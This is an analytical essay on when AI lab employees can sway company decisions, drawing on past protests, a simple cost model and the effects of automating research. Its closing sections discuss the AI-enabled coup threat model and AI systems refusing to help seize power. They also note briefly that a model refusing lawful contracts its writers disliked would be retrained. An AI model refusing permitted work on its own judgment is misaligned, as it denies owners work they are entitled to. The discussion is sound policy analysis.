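Belfield attributed AI researchers' early successes mainly to their scarcity and shared culture. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of DeepMind, advised researchers to "vote with their feet" if they disliked what a company did. They were scarce, he said, so "researchers individually have a lot of power". Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16 percent of people working in AI had already left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers.

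The best support for the scarcity theory, that staff have leverage when they are hard to replace, is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when nearly the whole workforce threatened to leave and the board gave in. But these staff have leverage only if they are prepared to withhold their work, and most of the DeepMind researchers who objected to Google's Pentagon contract in 2026 kept working.

Staff also have more leverage when a work stoppage hurts their employer quickly. Belfield expected disputes to hurt technology companies because their products need constant maintenance. Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, were less sure. They describe a union drive at a pork factory where the livestock department could stop the whole production line by refusing to let hogs off the trucks. When software engineers stop fixing bugs, the product usually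 keeps running, and the harm to the company builds slowly and is hard to measure. If researchers at a frontier lab stopped work, customers could keep using the current model. The lab would fall behind on the next one, which is a serious threat in a close race but may take months to show.

Boag and colleagues expected small groups of specialists to have the most power in technology companies. Their closest example was the group of influential Google engineers who refused to build a security feature the company needed for military work. But the feature was not especially difficult, and Google could have had others build it. Managers seem to have been reluctant to overrule respected colleagues, which gives employees less leverage than being irreplaceable would.

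The case that AI researchers share a culture has weakened since Belfield wrote. Belfield argued that they had common norms because they went to the same conferences and published on the same sites, but warned that a larger field might be less united. The University College London survey found researchers divided on most questions, and a far smaller share of Google's workforce signed a letter against military work in 2026 than in 2018. Reis also thinks AI workers have resisted less in recent years.

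Staff have been most united when their own interests were at stake. In November 2018, more than 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, at least four times as many as signed the letter against Project Maven. Google soon stopped forcing employees to take such complaints to private arbitration. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had their jobs and shares to protect. Staff have less reason to take a risk together when an AI system harms other people.

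Tan and colleagues suggest that protest can itself create unity. They found, using data on activism at technology companies, that social activism made labor activism more likely at the same company six months to a year later. They argue that people who protest together come to trust one another and come into conflict with management, and that some then organize over their own working conditions. Emily Mazo, one of the three researchers, told Tech Policy Press in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* that most workers who protested over social issues had been ignored or suffered retaliation.

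The union drive at Google DeepMind fits this pattern, since it grew out of anger over military work. But the finding is about whether workers organize, which they can do successfully without changing a product.

### Information, allies and divided leaders

Staff cannot object to a project they have never heard of. Cihon and colleagues describe a pattern they call powerful, in which someone leaks a controversial project to a reporter, the story starts a debate inside the company, and an open letter turns the concern into a demand. The leak also makes it safer for other employees to speak, because they don't have to reveal the story themselves. Project Maven and Google's censored search engine both followed this pattern. Microsoft's decision to cut off an Israeli military unit supports it even more strongly, because reporters had evidence that the customer had broken a written rule.

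Information alone is not enough, though. Google's staff learned of the Gemini contract before the company signed it, but their protest failed. Leaks seem to help most when they reveal something managers did not know or cannot defend. Google's managers knew what "any lawful purpose" meant and were willing to defend it.

Outside allies can hurt a company in ways its staff cannot. Belfield pointed out that Google is more sensitive to public opinion than Palantir because Google depends on the public using its services, while Palantir sells to a few large clients. The ChatGPT boycott of 2026, which came just before OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract, supports this. But the allies need to be numerous. In 2019 hundreds of employees at GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, asked it to cancel a contract with the US immigration authorities, and more than 700 outside developers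 signed a letter backing them. GitHub, which had tens of millions of users, kept the contract.

Allies can also prepare a solution long before a company is ready to accept it. Boag and colleagues trace the facial recognition moratoriums of June 2020 to years of academic research, civil rights campaigns and staff letters. When the protests over George Floyd's murder pressed companies to act, other people had already worked out and defended the option of suspending sales to the police. On this view, the Amazon employees whose letter failed in 2018 still contributed to the moratorium. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because one could give almost any failed protest some credit for a later success.

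An appendix to Belfield's paper treats employees as one of three "veto players" over military AI, alongside managers and the government. A veto player is a person or group whose agreement is necessary for any change. The events of 2026 count against classing employees this way, because Google changed its position without its employees' agreement. Employees can usually make a decision harder to carry out, but only a few can block one. Google's privacy staff could block an essential part of the censored search engine because their job gave them authority over personal data.

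Staff have more influence when powerful people already disagree with one another. At OpenAI in 2023, employees, investors and the dismissed executives all opposed the board. At Anthropic in 2026, the chief executive wanted to keep limits on military use. Sympathy from one senior person helps much less. Google still signed despite Jeff Dean's support for Anthropic's position.

Cihon and colleagues argue that workers have more influence when they can organize and speak to managers without fear of retaliation. Whistleblower laws and union rights help, but the cases suggest that authority over a step in the development process affects products more than protection for speech does. A tester who can speak freely may still lose the argument, but managers have to deal with the objection if a release requires the tester's approval.

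### What yielding costs the company

A simple model shows how several of these conditions fit together. A company that cares only about its own interests yields when

n × R + C > V

where n is the number of people it expects to leave if it goes ahead, R is the average cost of replacing one of them, C is the damage to its reputation, and V is the value of going ahead. The figures that follow are illustrative.

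Suppose 4,000 people sign a petition and managers expect 2 percent of them to leave. If each of those 80 departures costs $1 million in recruitment and lost work, the total is $80 million. That is more than the $9 million that Google's managers told staff the Project Maven contract was worth, but less than the $250 million a year that one Google sales executive expected the work to bring in. To give up that $250 million, the company would also have to expect more than $170 million of damage to its reputation.

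Google did give it up, even though probably well below 80 people resigned. Under the model, managers may have feared a much larger loss of staff and reputation than they suffered. They may also have given little weight to the $250 million, which was a forecast of revenue, not profit. If they thought they had only a 30 percent chance of getting that much, its expected value was $75 million, slightly less than the cost of the 80 departures. Small differences in such guesses can reverse the decision, so a protest may succeed at one company and fail at a similar one.

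Boag and colleagues take a similar rule from the labor organizer Jane McAlevey: "High concession costs require high power." McAlevey found that a vocal minority could win a campaign for janitors because the concessions were cheap, while nurses who wanted more staff on each ward might have to strike. Technology companies also make minor concessions fairly readily. After workers at Meta objected to a data collection program called MCI, the company let employees pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time, according to Tech Policy Press.

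The model also helps explain why protests became less effective. Boag and colleagues found that some early campaigns won with the public support of only 1 to 3 percent of the workforce. Companies then learned that bad press passes and that most people who sign a letter stay in their jobs, so managers lowered their estimates of both C and n. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, adds that companies now retaliate more and write contracts that bar them from canceling in response to pressure from workers. These contracts make yielding more expensive because the company would have to break them. Retaliation makes protest riskier for workers, and if it frightens supporters away, fewer will leave.

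Abdalla counted worker actions at Google and Microsoft reported in American newspapers and found that they peaked in the late 2010s. The later decline could mean that employees protested less or that newspapers covered protests less, and Abdalla could not separate the two.

By 2026, companies also had to weigh the risk of a supply-chain designation like Anthropic's. If refusing the Pentagon would cost a company $2 billion, 80 departures at $1 million each would cost only 4 percent as much.

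One weakness of the model is that it assumes executives care only about money. Amodei accepted a large loss over two limits he thought were right. The model also leaves out precedent. Managers may refuse a demand that is easy to meet because they expect a harder one to follow. Giving in may also lose them other employees who wanted to do the work.

### Whether another supplier steps in

If staff get their employer to refuse a project, another supplier may still take it on. To illustrate, suppose staff have an 80 percent chance of getting the employer to refuse, and there is then a 10 percent chance that no other supplier steps in. The chance that staff stop the project is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 percent. A campaign can therefore be very likely to succeed inside the company but unlikely to stop the project.

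In this example, staff could gain little by putting more pressure on their own employer. Raising the chance of a refusal from 80 to 100 percent would raise the combined chance that the employer refuses and nobody else steps in only from 8 to 10 percent. Raising the chance that nobody else steps in from 10 to 30 percent would instead triple the combined chance, from 8 to 24 percent.

When other suppliers could do the same work, staff at one company can prevent it only if those suppliers refuse too. If there were three other suppliers and each had an even chance of refusing, independently of the others, all three would refuse about 13 percent of the time. If they always acted together, the figure would be 50 percent. This was the reasoning behind "We Will Not Be Divided", the letter from Google and OpenAI employees.

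The most successful example of such coordination may be a pledge from December 2016. Donald Trump had said during his campaign that he would "certainly implement" a database of Muslims in the United States. After he won, 2,843 technology workers pledged not to help build databases that targeted people by religion or national origin. Boag and colleagues report that until then, Twitter had been the only large technology company to publicly oppose a registry. Facebook, Apple, Google, IBM, Microsoft and others then made similar commitments, and each announcement made the next easier. The Trump administration never pursued the registry.

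The companies gave up very little, because nobody had offered them a contract. Their refusal also probably would not have prevented a registry, because a list of people's names and religions needs only ordinary database software, which many contractors could have supplied. The administration may have dropped the idea for legal or political reasons. The pledge shows that employees can get competitors to take the same position, but it is weaker evidence that they can stop a determined government.

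The 8 percent figure leaves out some benefits of a refusal. The project may start later or work less well under another supplier, and critics may use the delay to get a law passed. It also leaves out a possible harm, since the replacement may accept fewer restrictions than the company that refused. And some employees object mainly because they don't want to take part in something they think is wrong, which a refusal achieves even if another supplier does the work.

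Displacement is less of a problem for changes to a model's behavior, because most users will not switch to another chatbot over one cautious answer, whereas an army that loses a supplier will immediately look for another. Suppose an engineer has a 30 percent chance of making a chatbot give safer advice about medicines, and nobody else would have made the change. If 90 percent of users stay after the change, the expected share who benefit is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27 percent. That is more than three times the figure for the refused project, although the two outcomes may differ greatly in importance.

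### Why leverage has risen for a few and fallen for most

The cost of replacing an employee varies widely within a company. In 2018, according to figures Belfield quotes, AI specialists with little experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year, and the best-known researchers could earn millions. Curi reported that in 2025, competition between labs raised pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. If three people left and each departure cost the company $100 million, the total would outweigh the $250 million project, even though the cost of 80 ordinary departures would not.

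Pay is only a rough guide to what a company loses when a researcher leaves, because the company also stops paying them. It loses the value of their work beyond their pay and the time it takes to find somebody else, and a competitor may gain some of its knowledge. Still, no company would offer such sums unless it thought the person was very hard to replace.

Elite researchers can also leave more easily than most people. Curi reports that labs give them favorable schedules for receiving their shares and let them speak quite freely on X, where some criticize their employers' strategy. Those who are already rich can afford to give up a salary, and other labs will compete to hire them. Curi concludes that some researchers have become nearly as influential as Altman or Amodei in setting the terms of the debate over AI safety and regulation. Their influence on products is harder to show. OpenAI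 dismissed three safety employees the day before Curi's article appeared, which suggests that it will not tolerate every kind of independence.

Most technology workers have moved in the opposite direction. In 2026 Meta sent layoff notices to 8,000 employees, a tenth of its staff. In July more than 100 Google employees rallied outside the company's headquarters while union leaders delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). They wanted guaranteed severance pay and an end to performance quotas. One of them, Parul Koul, described "an environment driven by fear". The petition had more than four times as many signatures as the letter against the Gemini contract had collected by early May, so Google's employees were still willing to sign petitions, but many were probably more worried about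 their own jobs than about the contract.

Layoffs frighten employees and can also remove their leverage. A company that plans to cut 8,000 jobs may be glad if 80 critics resign, since it won't have to pay them severance. In the model, R is then zero or negative for those employees, so their threat to leave has no force. Laura Nolan, the former Google engineer, said that companies want to move money into AI and think it may even replace engineers. She also thought technology workers had never organized well because their employers had usually treated them well.

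This split affects whose values count. In 2018 a junior engineer's signature mattered because executives worried about how many employees had signed. In 2026 they have more reason to ask which few researchers might leave. Those researchers may not share the concerns of the people who label data, moderate content or maintain the product. The shortage has also been mostly of people who can build the most capable models, so an ethicist or a privacy engineer who is just as committed may be much easier to replace.

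### Will automated research remove the leverage?

Even the elite may lose their leverage if AI can do their work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people in power have always needed other people to cooperate with them. A dictator needs soldiers and officials, and an executive needs employees. Those people limit what a leader can do because they can refuse, delay or tell outsiders what is happening. If AI systems could do all this work and obeyed only the leader, that limit would disappear.

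Davidson and colleagues wrote mainly about attempts to seize control of a country, but their argument also applies to an ordinary dispute at a lab. Once AI can replace a researcher, R falls towards zero, and the number of researchers threatening to resign no longer matters to the company. Damage to its reputation might still restrain it. But reporters often depend on employees for information about a lab, so a lab with few employees would have fewer people who could expose it.

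The argument depends on AI being able to work without much human help, and the evidence on this is mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind disclosed that AI wrote most of its production code, but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company had not seen its own progress speed up significantly. The following month, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

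The 88 percent figure shows that DeepMind still needs people, but not that it needs any particular person. If most of the steering consists of checking routine changes, any of thousands of engineers could do it. Automation could then reduce the average engineer's leverage well before it removed the need for engineers.

In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its AI timelines. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Shortly before, none of them had put the odds of its arriving before 2029 above 50%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. If they are right, the researchers with the largest pay packages could lose most of their bargaining power within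 about a year.

AI is much weaker at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of research proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the model's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Newer models were no better. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two of them scored near chance and one scored below it.

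AI does well when it can measure success. In a study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), AI agents working at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The two studies suggest that labs may automate experiments before they automate decisions about which problems matter. If so, the people who make those decisions would keep their influence longest.

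However, a lab needs good judgment about safety research only as far as it wants good safety research. If executives care mainly about capability, they may accept a model's poor judgment of safety proposals and let the human experts leave. TASTE therefore gives safety researchers less protection than it first seems to, unless the law or customers require the work or executives are afraid to go without it.

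### Would the remaining overseers matter more?

Automation might instead concentrate leverage in the few people who stay. If AI agents do the experiments and a small team checks them, each member of that team is responsible for a much larger share of the lab's work. Losing one member could hold up more research than losing a whole group does today. Cihon and colleagues note that larger groups of workers find it harder to organize and agree, so a small team might also act together more easily.

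Suppose automation lets a lab cut its research staff from 1,000 people to 50, and the cost of losing each one rises from $1 million to $20 million. If 5 percent of the researchers object strongly enough to leave, the expected loss is $50 million both before and after the cut. The researchers' total leverage is the same, but fewer people hold it.

In practice the total would probably fall. Many of the 950 people who had lost their jobs could replace an overseer, so losing one might cost the company far less than $20 million. The company could also choose the 50 for their loyalty and pay them enough to keep them. Among 1,000 employees, some are almost bound to disagree with any decision, but a group of 50 may include nobody who does. Executives in a hurry could also decide that AI agents no longer need so much checking.

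The remaining overseers would have more leverage if the company could not legally go ahead without them. Amodei's proposed federal law would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, but such a rule gives overseers leverage only if the company cannot replace them with more compliant people. The law would need to protect overseers from being fired for refusing to approve something, a protection that existing whistleblower laws mostly do not provide.

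AI systems might also refuse. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train models not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and check them for secret loyalties. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic already instructs the model not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power this way. If training makes such a rule hold, the convictions of the people who wrote it could still restrain a lab that no longer needed most of its researchers. But the rule would cover only extreme cases. A model that refused every lawful contract the rule's writers disliked would be of little use to its owner, who could retrain it.
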